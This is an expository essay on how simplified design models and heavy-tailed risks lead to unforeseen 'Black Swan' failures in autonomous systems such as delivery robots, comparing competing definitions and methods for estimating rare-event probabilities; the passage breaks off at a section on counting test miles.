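# Simplified Models and Black Swan Events in the Design of Autonomous Systems

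## Design models, their assumptions and the idea of a Black Swan

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions for long stretches without a human operator. Examples include robotaxis, drones, planetary landers and the wheeled robots that deliver meals along city pavements. The system's architect is the engineer or team that decides its structure, its requirements and what it must be able to cope with. Because no architect can design for the world in full detail, architects design and test against a design model, which is a simplified description of the system, its surroundings and the people nearby. Most of what they leave out never matters, but occasionally it includes an event that does severe harm and that nobody on the design team expected. Engineers call such an event a Black Swan. Risk researchers disagree about how broadly the term should apply, which matters in practice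 because calling an accident a Black Swan can suggest that nobody could have prevented it.

In September 2022, a Serve Robotics delivery robot reached a street corner near Hollywood High School in Los Angeles that police had taped off while they dealt with a suspected shooting. According to Gizmodo's *Food Delivery Robot Crashed a Crime Scene*, the robot moved about in front of the tape until a cameraman lifted the tape, then rolled through and past a group of officers. Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024), in *AIC-Based Unforeseen Emergent Scenarios (Black Swan Events) Discovery Method for Autonomous Systems*, treat the episode as a failure of the autonomous system in a situation its architect had not foreseen. They write that the robot and the cameraman cooperated without having planned to, and that the robot might have destroyed evidence.

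Their account leaves out the remote operator. Serve's robots drive themselves along the pavement, but company policy at the time put a human in charge at every intersection and whenever a robot could not find its way round an obstacle within 30 seconds. According to TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn't have* (2022), the operator took over at the corner, paused at the tape, saw bystanders raise it and apparently wave the robot on, and decided to proceed. This version comes from Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, who had an interest in clearing the machine, but it fits the eyewitness account if the operator was already steering when the robot was looking for a way round. *Video Shows Self-Driving Delivery Robot Invading Crime Scene* (Hope, 2022) quotes the company's public statement, which attributed the failure to "human error".

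In engineering, an assumption is something that the design model takes as true and that the system is not built to check. Serve's existing rule for barrier tape was to find another route. The rule depended on two assumptions about people: that the operator would apply it, and that a police barrier stays where the police put it. A man with no authority over the barrier lifted it, and the operator read the gesture as permission, so a better tape detector would not have helped. Kashani's list of remedies afterwards included new rules for what to do when someone tries to wave a robot through a barricade, which suggests that operators had no such rules before.

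### What a design model contains and why it must simplify

Before a robot can cross a road, its designer has to describe the machine, its surroundings and the people involved, keeping some details of each and leaving out the rest. The description of the machine includes its braking distance, the range of its sensors, how often parts fail and what the software does with an object it cannot classify. The surroundings include kerbs, signals, light and weather. For people, the designer describes how fast pedestrians walk, how readily drivers give way and how a remote operator is likely to act.

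Models have to leave out detail because the influences on a system multiply. In *Chasing the Black Swan*, on the safety of nuclear warheads at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, Jones (2023) compares a complete list of a system's states and influences to the physicists' search for a full account of subatomic particles and forces. He borrows an example from a 1964 film in which a bird strikes an aircraft engine. The jolt spills the captain's coffee onto an unsealed equipment box, disturbing circuits that shut down the other engine. Because the airfield is congested, the captain heads for a nearby beach, where the aircraft hits a pier that a contractor should have removed the week before. Hardly any architect would have included the coffee, the pier and the contractor's schedule in one model.

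Warhead designers keep the system simple and its parts independent, so that there is less to describe and less to miss. The architect of a street robot cannot limit the system this way, because the street is open to everyone. The architect has to set the limits in writing instead, by stating the conditions in which the robot will run and taking much else as given.

Architects make some assumptions that are so ordinary that nobody thinks to write them down. *Black Swan workshop 20 February 2014* (2014), a participant's notes from a meeting on risk in the Norwegian oil industry, gives an example from the 1970s, when engineers had to decide how tall to make the supports of offshore platforms. Years later the seabed subsided and the platforms sank with it, and operators kept them in service much longer than the designers had anticipated.

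A simple dice game shows how much a risk calculation can depend on one assumption. In slides for Offshore Norge, the Norwegian offshore industry's association, the risk researcher Terje Aven describes a bet that pays 6 on any throw from one to five and costs 24 on a six. If the die is fair, the player gains an average of (5/6 × 6) − (1/6 × 24) = 1 per throw. If a six comes up one time in five, the player breaks even on average. If it comes up one time in four, the player loses an average of 1.5 per throw. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases, so checking it would not reveal that the player had the wrong die. Aven's checklist for risk analysts therefore includes a separate assessment of how far each assumption might deviate from the truth and what would follow if it did.

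### Where the detail goes missing

Five parts of a design model are especially prone to this: the surroundings, other people's behaviour, the system's own sensors and software, the human fallback, and the fleet as a whole. Pavement robots provide examples of nearly all five.

An autonomous system's surroundings contain more kinds of objects than any list could cover. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares*, reports a talk by Serve's co-founder MJ Burk Chun about a robot that froze in front of a pet baby goat on a Los Angeles pavement. Its sensors could detect a human pedestrian, but its training data had not prepared the software for a goat. Stopping only delayed the robot, but the consequences might be worse for a faster machine or one that cannot stop safely.

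Architects also simplify how other people behave, usually by generalising from the place where they gathered their data. Serve tuned its routing to Los Angeles, where traffic is heavy and drivers race to make turns at fast intersections. The same routing proved too timid in Miami Beach, where drivers cruise. That assumption erred on the side of caution, but some people mistreat the robots. Kashani told Semafor (*Robot companies contend with human mischief*, 2026) that the company now pays to repair robots that passers-by have kicked or ridden on.

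The model treats the system's own sensors and software as components with known abilities, and architects often count on one to compensate when another fails. In March 2026 a Serve robot in Chicago drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), Kashani explained that the robot carries three internal sensors as well as several cameras, so that "when one fails the others catch that failure". This time all three sensors failed at once. Video from the robot showed that the glass was hard to see. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, said that visibility depends on light and season, because the panes collect dirt over the winter that makes them easier to detect, and a rainstorm can make them transparent again.

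Two days later a robot from a rival company, Coco Robotics, hit another Chicago bus shelter, and this time a remote operator contributed to the crash. Many autonomous systems rely on remote assistance, in which staff at a distance advise a machine that is unsure what to do. At Serve and Coco, these staff can also steer the robot. Designers tend to model this person as a backup that works when everything else has failed. Coco's operator saw the scene through the robot's sensors, in the same dull light, and chose a path around one of the shelter's posts that led through the glass. The company then told its operators that robots should never travel through bus shelters, even when the way looks clear.

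The last simplification is to model one machine on one trip when the company runs hundreds of machines every day. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017) calculates that an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on one offshore installation has a probability of about 1 in 100 across a hundred of them, and should then not be very surprising. In *Dragons, black swans and decisions*, Ale, Hartford and Slater (2020) put the chance that an airliner fails to arrive at 1 in 5 million per flight. Any single passenger can reasonably ignore that risk, but with some 37 million flights a year, it amounts to seven or eight lost aircraft annually. An architect who pictures one machine among humans may also forget about other machines. The AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics delivery robot* lists a reported collision in West Hollywood in December 2024 between a Serve robot and a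 Waymo robotaxi, two autonomous systems from different firms.

### Scenarios, edge cases and tails

A design model covers a stated set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, times) in which the system is meant to work. Engineers call this set the operational design domain. Serve changed that domain when it took its robots from Los Angeles to Miami Beach, and an assumption that had held in the first city stopped holding in the second. Within the domain, architects write scenarios, which describe courses of events that the system may meet and must handle. Serve evidently had a scenario in which the robot comes to a taped-off street, since a rule existed for it, but seems not to have had one in which a stranger then lifts the tape.

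An edge case is a situation that is rare, or that is missing from the data and scenarios the architect used to build the system. Kumar uses the term in the second sense, for things that developers and simulators have not yet modelled. An edge case in this sense need not be rare. Rain on clean glass is common in Chicago, but it was still an edge case for the robots.

Some engineers want to drop the term "edge case" for systems built on machine learning. Al-Shareefy and colleagues point out that it comes from conventional software, where inputs have identifiable limits. If a program accepts whole numbers from 1 to 100, a tester can check the edges by trying 0, 1, 100 and 101. Nobody can specify the largest or smallest "human" in an image, so testers can't tell where the edge is or whether they have reached it. Their example is face recognition, where people in COVID-19 masks were a problem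 because the training data had too few of them, not because masked faces lie at the extreme of any scale.

They prefer the phrase "Unforeseen Emergent Scenario" and treat it as another name for a Black Swan event. Their objection to "edge case" is sound, but their definition of the new term is too broad. It covers any less expected situation in which the system has to make the right decision, which includes the baby goat as well as the disaster. Surgeons had also worn masks for generations before 2020, so whatever surprised the designers of face recognition was not unknown to the world.

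Statisticians instead describe rarity by position in a probability distribution. A tail event lies far out in the distribution and is rare and usually severe. A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme or individually rare events together carry much of the total risk. This can happen when a single event is so large that it outweighs all the others. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who made the Black Swan famous, uses "Extremistan" in the *Glossary* to his book for the domain where one observation can shift the total, and "Mediocristan" for the domain where no single observation matters much. A heavy tail can also arise when each event is modest and rare but there are very many kinds of event. Suppose a million different oddities each occur once in ten million trips. An architect could dismiss any one of them, yet about one trip in ten would encounter at least one. Burk Chun meant this second pattern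 when she called the goat a "long tail problem".

### The dispute over what counts as a Black Swan

Europeans assumed all swans were white until 1697, when the Dutch navigator Willem de Vlamingh found black ones in Australia. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb defines a Black Swan as an event with three properties. It is an outlier, because nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility; it has an extreme impact; and after it happens, people construct explanations that make it seem predictable. The third property is a warning to anyone who studies accidents, because a convincing explanation afterwards does not prove that anyone could have predicted the accident.

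Taleb distinguished Black Swans from a milder category, Gray Swans, which includes earthquakes and stock market crashes. People know that these events happen and can partly account for them, but cannot fully work out their properties or calculate them precisely.

He also argues that whether an event is a Black Swan depends on the observer. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. He writes that the most severe mistake his readers make is to look for an event that would be a Black Swan to every observer. In the same prologue, he argues that models are wrong only in particular applications, which their users discover after the fact. He therefore concludes that robustness to errors deserves more effort than better prediction.

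Whether an event is a surprise depends on the observer, so the term "Black Swan" can be applied widely, and Ale and colleagues complain that it has been. In their understanding, a pure Black Swan surprised everybody, but by 2020 writers were also applying the term to events that surprised only some people and to events that experts had considered and dismissed as too improbable. They partly blame Taleb. They say his long discussions of underestimated probabilities "watered down" the idea, and they consider his main example, the financial crisis of 2007, entirely predictable.

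Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, made the wider usage systematic by defining a black swan as a surprising extreme event relative to one's knowledge or beliefs and distinguishing three types. He also contributed to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's report, which explains these types using the example of a man called John who drinks from a container of water every day and one day swallows poison.

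An unknown unknown is an event that nobody knows about, as when a new type of virus appears. An unknown known is an event that the person at risk doesn't know about but other people do. John had never imagined poison in the container, though anyone who had looked into the matter could have told him it was possible. The third type is an event that someone has considered but judged negligibly improbable. Suppose analysts had listed the poisonous liquids that might get into the container and excluded one on physical grounds. If the real conditions differed from those in the analysis, that liquid could still get in, and it would surprise the analysts as much as John.

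Some real cases fit more than one category. According to the association's report, engineers believed until about 1960 that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this belief but used too little gas, and later trials with larger volumes showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open air. An open-air explosion before 1960 could be called an unknown unknown, because the whole profession was ignorant of the danger, or an event judged negligible, because the profession had considered the possibility and tested it. Either way, the experiments were a simplified model of the world that left out the effect of scale.

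Flage and Aven (2015) add in *Emerging risk* that an event's classification can change over time as knowledge grows. An unknown unknown can become an unknown known as soon as one laboratory publishes. They reserve the term "emerging risk" for known unknowns, where people have weak knowledge but some justified grounds for expecting a new kind of event.

Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, reject the wider definition. They would keep "black swan" for unknown unknowns alone, and they argue that Aven's broader usage is misleading and counterproductive in risk management. Because the broader usage includes events that other specialists knew about and events that the analysts wrongly dismissed, it could excuse a failure to consult those specialists or a bad estimate. A company that had skimped on its hazard studies could truthfully call the resulting accident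 a black swan, and the public would take this to mean that no one was to blame.

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineering risk analyst at Stanford, had documented that kind of excuse three years earlier. *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"* (Paté-Cornell, 2012) observes that people in industry and government have used both images as reasons to wait for an accident before addressing the risk. She uses black swans to represent epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and perfect storms to represent aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, as when known forces that rarely coincide happen to do so. In Stanford's account of her work, *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012), a true black swan is an event people could not imagine because they had known nothing like it, and the AIDS virus is one of very few examples. A perfect storm can be analysed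 in advance because people have observed its component events, and how they depend on one another, many times before.

Paté-Cornell and the Norwegian association's report disagree about how to classify combinations of events. The report treats an unforeseen combination of events and conditions as an important form of black swan, because risk analysts tend to miss such combinations or dismiss them as negligible. It reserves "perfect storm" for phenomena whose variation is understood well enough for experts to predict how often extremes will occur, such as wave heights at sea. Paté-Cornell doesn't require such good statistics. If the parts have been seen before, an analyst can construct the combination and assign it a probability, even with no record of the whole. The Chicago bus shelters fit her view, because clean panes, cloud and the difficulty sensors have with glass were all familiar,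 and an engineer could have combined them on paper.

### One event under each definition

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Shrader-Frechette (2011) notes in *Fukushima, Flawed Epistemology, and Black-Swan Events* that many experts called the disaster a black swan and completely unpredictable. Paté-Cornell replies that earthquakes in 869 and 1611 had caused similar waves on the same coast and that the plant's designers ignored them.

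| Definition | What decides the matter | Verdict on Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Taleb | Whether anything in the past convincingly pointed to the event, for a given observer | A Black Swan for people who had never heard of the earlier waves; at most a Gray Swan for a reader of the records |
| Aven | Whether the event was a surprise relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs | An unknown known for an engineer unaware of the records; an event judged negligible for one who knew them and set them aside |
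| Haugen and Vinnem | Whether the event was unknown to everyone | Not a black swan |
| Paté-Cornell | Whether people had known anything like it | Not a black swan, and "perfect storm" is no excuse either |

The physical event is the same in every row, but under Taleb's definition and Aven's, whether it is a black swan depends on whose knowledge is considered. The claim "Fukushima was a black swan" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker says for whom. Haugen and Vinnem avoid this problem by using the whole world's knowledge as the standard, and Paté-Cornell comes close to doing the same.

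Fukushima also strongly supports Haugen and Vinnem's argument, because experts called it a Black Swan even though the historical record was available. Yet the wider definition excuses nobody if people specify which type of Black Swan they mean. Calling the tsunami an unknown known means that the knowledge existed and the designers failed to find it, which is closer to an accusation than a defence. According to the Norwegian report, surprises largely signify a failure to see what is coming, "even when we ought to". Aven separates the types because they call for different measures. The architect can consult people who know more about an unknown known, and can re-examine the assumptions behind a judgement that an event is negligible, as with the die, but neither step helps with an unknown unknown.

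Another reason to prefer the wide definition in engineering is that, according to the same report, unknown unknowns are fairly unlikely in an industry with strong knowledge and long experience, such as petroleum. If so, the narrow definition would limit the term "Black Swan" to events that engineers in such industries hardly ever meet, and would leave them without a word for the surprises that do occur. Delivery robots and robotaxis have a much shorter history, so they may face more unknown unknowns, but the surprises in Los Angeles and Chicago were not of that kind.

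The wide definition can be misused. A company can blame a black swan without saying which type it means, and its own managers may then see nothing to put right. Haugen and Vinnem's warning about poor risk management still applies in such cases. It is most useful for an architect to define a black swan as a severe event that comes as a surprise given what the designers knew or believed, and to state plainly who else knew of the risk. For example, engineers at the University of Pennsylvania published a study in 2025 that dealt with the difficulty of seeing clean glass, the year before two companies' robots drove through the glass of the Chicago shelters.

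## How a simplified model makes a severe event look too rare

After an architect has thought of a severe event, the estimate of how often it will happen also comes from a simplified model, and for rare events that estimate tends to be too low. Analysts may choose a probability distribution whose tail falls off too fast, or leave out the chance that the model itself is wrong. They may also misjudge how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, even when the world has not changed.

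### The wrong shape of distribution

Suppose a company records how far its delivery drones overshoot the centre of the landing pad. One landing in 100 overshoots by more than 2 metres. A wall stands 4 metres from the centre, and the architect wants to know how often a drone will hit it. The records contain few or no overshoots that long, so the architect fits a curve to the shorter ones and estimates the answer from the curve's tail.

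The usual choice is the normal curve, the bell shape that arises when many small, independent influences add up. On a normal curve centred on the pad, the distance that has a 1 in 100 chance of being exceeded is 2.33 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures the curve's spread). The wall is twice as far away, at 4.65 standard deviations, and the chance of exceeding that distance is about 1.6 in a million.

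A power law gives a very different answer. If its exponent is 3, the chance of exceeding a distance is inversely proportional to the cube of that distance, so doubling the distance divides the chance by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A chance of 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 800.

| Overshoot of more than | Normal curve | Power law, exponent 3 | Power law relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | the same |
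| 4 metres | 1.6 in a million | 1.25 in a thousand | about 760 times |
| 6 metres | 1.5 in a trillion | 1 in 2,700 | about 250 million times |

With 10,000 landings a day, the normal curve predicts that a drone will hit the wall about once every two months. The power law predicts 12 or 13 hits a day. A simulator's model of how hard other drivers brake can also have too thin a tail.

A few hundred landings may not show which curve is right. Even if the power law is true, the first 500 landings are slightly more likely than not to include no overshoot beyond 4 metres. The company would need about 2,400 landings for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Most of the data come from the middle of the distribution, where thin-tailed and heavy-tailed bell curves look much alike.

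Formal tests are of limited help in identifying the type of tail. Heyde and Kou (2004), in *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions*, explain why popular methods have surprising difficulty telling exponential-type tails from power-type tails, and why a clear answer takes particularly large samples. *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (2011) reports how often eight tests rejected an exponential distribution when the data came from a Student distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails. When the tail exponent was 3, the tests succeeded in 55 to 78 per cent of trials with 500 observations and in 73 to 95 per cent with 1,000. When the exponent was 4, they succeeded in only 23 to 48 per cent of trials with 500 observations. The normal curve has a thinner tail than the exponential and should be easier to rule out, but an architect rarely knows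 in advance that the normal curve is the only alternative to a power law.

Analysts can reduce such mistakes by leaving unclear cases undecided. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) describes a trial on synthetic data in which a forced choice between a power law and a log-normal distribution was wrong uncomfortably often at moderate sample sizes. When the method could return "undecided", the share of wrong classifications fell to a few per thousand. Allowing that result is good statistical practice, but an architect who receives it must still choose where to put the wall.

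Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that a heavy-tailed process can easily be mistaken for a thin-tailed one because it goes through long periods without extreme events, whereas a single extreme event can rule out a thin tail. In the drone example, the chance of at least one wall strike in the first 1,000 landings is about 1 in 600 under the normal curve and 71 per cent under the power law. One strike would therefore be strong evidence against the normal curve, but 1,000 landings without a strike would be only weak evidence for it.

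Taleb applies this reasoning to the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. He says that at least two partners called the loss a "10 sigma" event, ten standard deviations from the average, and thought this cleared them of incompetence. A normal curve gives such an event a probability of roughly 1 in 10²³, while a power-law curve with exponent 2 gives it 1 in 203. By Bayes' rule, even someone who was 99.9999 per cent sure of the normal curve before the loss should afterwards give that curve a probability of only about 2 in 10¹⁵. When something happens that a model rated as practically impossible, the model is probably wrong, and this conclusion depends little on the calculation's artificial limit of two candidate curves.

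An analyst who correctly chooses a bell curve can still underestimate the chance of an extreme event by treating the curve's spread as known. In *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, Taleb (2012) takes a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, for which the chance of exceeding 6, four standard deviations above the mean, is about 32 in a million. He then supposes that the standard deviation is uncertain by a fifth, and is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8. The smaller value reduces the chance to 0.3 in a million, and the larger one raises it to about 430 in a million. The average is about 215 in a million, nearly seven times the original figure. It is higher because a chance of 32 in a million can fall by at most that amount but can rise by much more.

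The estimate of that error has an error of its own, and so on. In *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2019), five layers of 10 per cent error multiply the chance of exceeding five standard deviations by 146, while five layers of 1 per cent error raise it by about 15 per cent. (The captions of the paper's two tables swap these error rates, as a recalculation from its formula shows.) Taleb and Cirillo accept that analysts have to stop adding layers at some point, but ask them to declare the stopping point as a subjective choice.

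### The chance that the argument is unsound

A safety report may use the right curve with honest margins and still be wrong, because it left out a cause, confused two units or multiplied failure probabilities as if the failures were independent. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report can only give the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

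P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The first term is the report's figure, weighted by the chance that the report is right. The second term is the risk that remains if the report is wrong.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its vehicle will fail catastrophically once in a billion hours. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument for this claim is seriously flawed, in which case the rate would be once in 100,000 hours. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.999 failures per billion hours to the reviewer's estimate, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10. The total is about 11 failures per billion hours, or about eleven times the manufacturer's figure.

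Nearly all of that total comes from the second term, which affects how the manufacturer should spend its money. Improving the vehicle until the calculated rate is ten times lower reduces the total by only about 8 per cent. Halving the chance of a flaw, for example by paying an outside team to redo the analysis, reduces it by about 45 per cent.

To check whether a flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is too pessimistic, Ord and colleagues look at how often experts make mistakes. One analysis of biomedical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones get. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, although they have every reason to be careful. Roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, largely because of rounding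 and transcription errors. None of these figures comes from engineering safety cases, and many such errors would not change a conclusion, but the figures still make it hard to believe that only one argument in a billion fails.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into failures of theory, of the model and of calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody then knew about radioactive heating. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. Model failure is the kind most relevant to simplification, and their example is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The bomb's designers understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield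 was 15, most of it from the omitted reaction.

Their test case for the formula was the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva. Some people feared that its collisions could create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The standard reassurance is that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, many of them more energetic, and have not destroyed the Moon or the stars. The safety case for an earlier accelerator, at Brookhaven in the United States, used a version of this argument to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the limit that the argument was supposed to place on the risk.

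The Brookhaven argument turned out to have a flaw. Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because in a universe where such disasters happen, observers exist only on planets that have escaped them. When they corrected for this, their upper limit on the risk was under 1 in a trillion per year, which made the accelerator look safer than the original argument had.

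For the Large Hadron Collider, CERN had a stronger report with three successive arguments. Black holes would evaporate; if they did not, they would be unable to shed their electric charge; and if they were both stable and neutral, cosmic rays would already have made enough of them to destroy stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues asked how low the risk had to be for the experiment to be acceptable on that report alone. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and 6.5 billion lives were at stake, then P(X|not A)P(not A), the probability that the argument was flawed and disaster followed, had to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments of this quality were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent. They found no argument for a figure that low and concluded that the report should not settle the question. The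 collider has since run without disaster, which was also by far the most likely outcome under their analysis.

The obvious objection is that P(X|not A) is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it for the collider. The blog Reflective Altruism, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, makes a related complaint about arguments elsewhere that assign a non-trivial probability to an implausible claim without significant new evidence. By the same method, a critic could inflate any risk simply by picking a larger number. The manufacturer's example shows how much depends on the choice:

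| Failure rate per hour if the argument is flawed | Total estimate compared with the claim |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1.1 times |
| 1 in a million | 2 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 times |

Ord and colleagues reply that we can still tell the direction of the correction. When a report claims an extremely low probability, almost any plausible value of P(X|not A) will be higher, so the total goes up. A reviewer can also ask, as they did with the collider, how small P(X|not A) would have to be for the claim to stand. Here it would have to be well below 1 in a million per hour, and the manufacturer would need a reason to believe this that doesn't depend on the argument in doubt.

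Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* suggests that if an argument fails, a reader should go back to whatever probability seemed right before hearing it. For a new model of delivery robot, that could be the recorded failure rate of earlier robots of the same kind. For the first machine of its type, there may be no such record, and the objection is then a strong one. The formula is therefore useful for limiting how small a risk figure one argument can support, but not for producing a precise figure.

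### Misjudging a world that does not change

In *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024; ICLR 2025), Lee, Park and colleagues argue that Black Swans can also surprise people in a world whose rules stay fixed, because people misjudge how harmful an event would be and how likely it is. They call this a "spatial black swan event" in the conference abstract. Machine learning researchers often attribute Black Swans to a changing environment instead.

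Lee and colleagues work with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of how a machine makes choices. It lists the states the machine can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each combination of state and action, with losses counted as negative rewards. They then add two distortions from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. One changes the perceived size of a loss, and the other changes the perceived probabilities.

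A combination of state and action is a spatial black swan if its true loss exceeds the perceived loss by more than a set amount and it has a small but positive probability that the person perceives as zero. For example, suppose a delivery robot jams a wheel on a railway crossing in 1 of every 10,000 moves, with a true loss of 1,000 units. If its architect thinks a jam would lose 50 units and will never happen, the jam qualifies under a loss threshold of 500 and a probability threshold of 1 in 1,000. If the architect knows the true loss but thinks a jam is impossible, the jam does not qualify. It would still be a bad surprise, so this definition is narrower than Aven's.

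Lee and colleagues prove that these distortions don't affect which plan is best if the machine makes a single choice or its world has only two states, because the distortions change the sizes of rewards and probabilities but not their order. With three states and two steps, the best plan in the distorted world can differ from the best plan in the real one.

According to the paper's main theorem, as the machine gathers longer records, its estimates converge on the world as the person perceives it. Under certain conditions, a gap between that perceived world and the real one remains however long the records are. This is the most useful part of the paper for an architect. If a company's software logs every near miss as a routine stop, collecting ten times as many logs will only make the company more confident in the wrong figure.

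The paper's summary does not make the theorem's limits clear. The formula for the remaining gap gives a value above zero only if the misjudged losses fill more than half of the range of possible losses, but most people think of a Black Swan as confined to the far end of that range. Another theorem is meant to show how often people should correct their perceptions. It gives the number of steps needed for a machine to reach a chosen probability of having met a spatial black swan. As printed, its formula requires fewer steps for a higher probability, so it cannot be used to schedule corrections.

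The mathematical definition also assumes that people underrate rare losses, but Lee and colleagues' introductory example shows the opposite. In it, most people would pay 15 to insure against a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is only 10. Lee and colleagues also mention workers in dangerous jobs who underestimate the risk because they have never seen an accident, and people who overestimate the risk of plane crashes because the news reports them all. An architect whose tests have shown no failures is in much the same position as those workers, but the study did not measure how engineers judge rare failures.

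Lee and colleagues offer cases instead. In May 1961 Victor Prather tested a space suit on a balloon flight to 113,720 feet, came down in the sea as planned, and drowned. He had opened his faceplate for fresh air, and the suit filled with water when he slipped during the recovery. Everyone involved knew that water gets in through an opening, so his death fits the hypothesis well. The collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 fits less well. Lee and colleagues say that only investors' perception changed during the bank's last 72 hours, but a bank depends on investors' willingness to lend, so a change in their perception changes the bank's circumstances.

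Whether a world counts as unchanging is also partly a matter of definition. Lee and colleagues prove that every black swan falls within some interval short enough to count as stationary. They also assume that the person knows every state that exists. They handle an unimagined state by adding it to the model with probability zero and its true reward, but the first condition of their definition excludes events whose reward is perceived correctly. Their account therefore describes Aven's third type of black swan, an event that someone considered and judged negligible, and leaves out unknown unknowns.

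Lee's slides for a talk on the work, *A Hypothesis on Black Swan in Unchanging Environments* (2024), suggest that developers should deliberately overestimate the likelihood of a dangerous event when the training data contain no example of it. This is sensible advice if someone can name the event.

### When simplification does no harm

Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it predicts the features that matter at the precision required. Newton's mechanics is wrong in detail but adequate for most engineering. The danger from model error also depends on how small the claimed probability is. If a report puts a risk at 10 per cent, a small chance that the report is flawed might change the figure to 10.001 per cent, a negligible difference. Not every flaw raises the estimate. In Alexander's example of a lottery with a billion players, a mistaken idea of how the draw works gives no reason to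 think that any particular player is more likely to win.

A thin-tailed model also does little damage when something limits the loss. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a fire insurer whose claims follow a power law. A commenter replies that the claims must have a limit, since the insurer can lose no more than the value of everything it covers. *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (2010) shows that sums of heavy-tailed quantities behave like sums of light-tailed ones when the limit is low enough, but still behave like heavy-tailed sums when it is too high. In practice the analyst usually cannot observe where the limit lies, but an architect can build one into the system. For example, a speed governor on a pavement robot limits the force of a collision, whatever the robot failed to foresee. The governor does not reduce the number of odd situations the robot will meet, and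 *What's Hard About Long Tails?* accepts that such situations cause most long-tail problems.

Other simplifications lead to too much caution. An architect who treats every road as wet will overestimate braking distances on dry days, and one who assumes a power law when the distribution is normal will move the wall further back than necessary. Too much caution can also be a problem, as Serve found when its robots proved too timid for Miami Beach. Lee and colleagues warn that planning for the worst case can lead to avoiding every risky activity.

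Cautious inputs also protect only against errors in the quantities that a model includes. Ord and colleagues argue that using the most extreme values compatible with the data is not enough, because the theory, the model or the arithmetic may still be wrong. If the designers of Castle Bravo had planned for 8 megatons, the top of their predicted range, the explosion would still have been almost twice as large.

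## The view that rare failures can be measured: test miles, rare-event simulation and extreme value theory

Small risk figures are easy to get wrong, but without figures an architect has no clear way to decide when a system is safe enough to release. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) proposes estimating the probability of an accident in ordinary traffic. No car on a public road can be guaranteed never to crash, because another driver may hit it. Nobody can write down every exception to the traffic rules in advance, either. The paper gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether the car drove correctly depends on how much it endangered other people.

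Estimating the probability of a rare failure can also distinguish designs that perform alike on average. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) compared two AI drivers in a simulated car race. Their average scores were 903 and 899, a difference much smaller than the usual variation from race to race. The chance of a disastrous score, 150 or less, was about 25 in a million for the first driver and 9.5 in a million for the second.

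People who certify machines also have reason to want a number for the failure rate, because a regulator can challenge an upper limit whose assumptions are written out. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, warns that "we found no failures" can mislead when failures are rare, since ordinary testing may never reach the conditions that cause them.

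### Counting test miles

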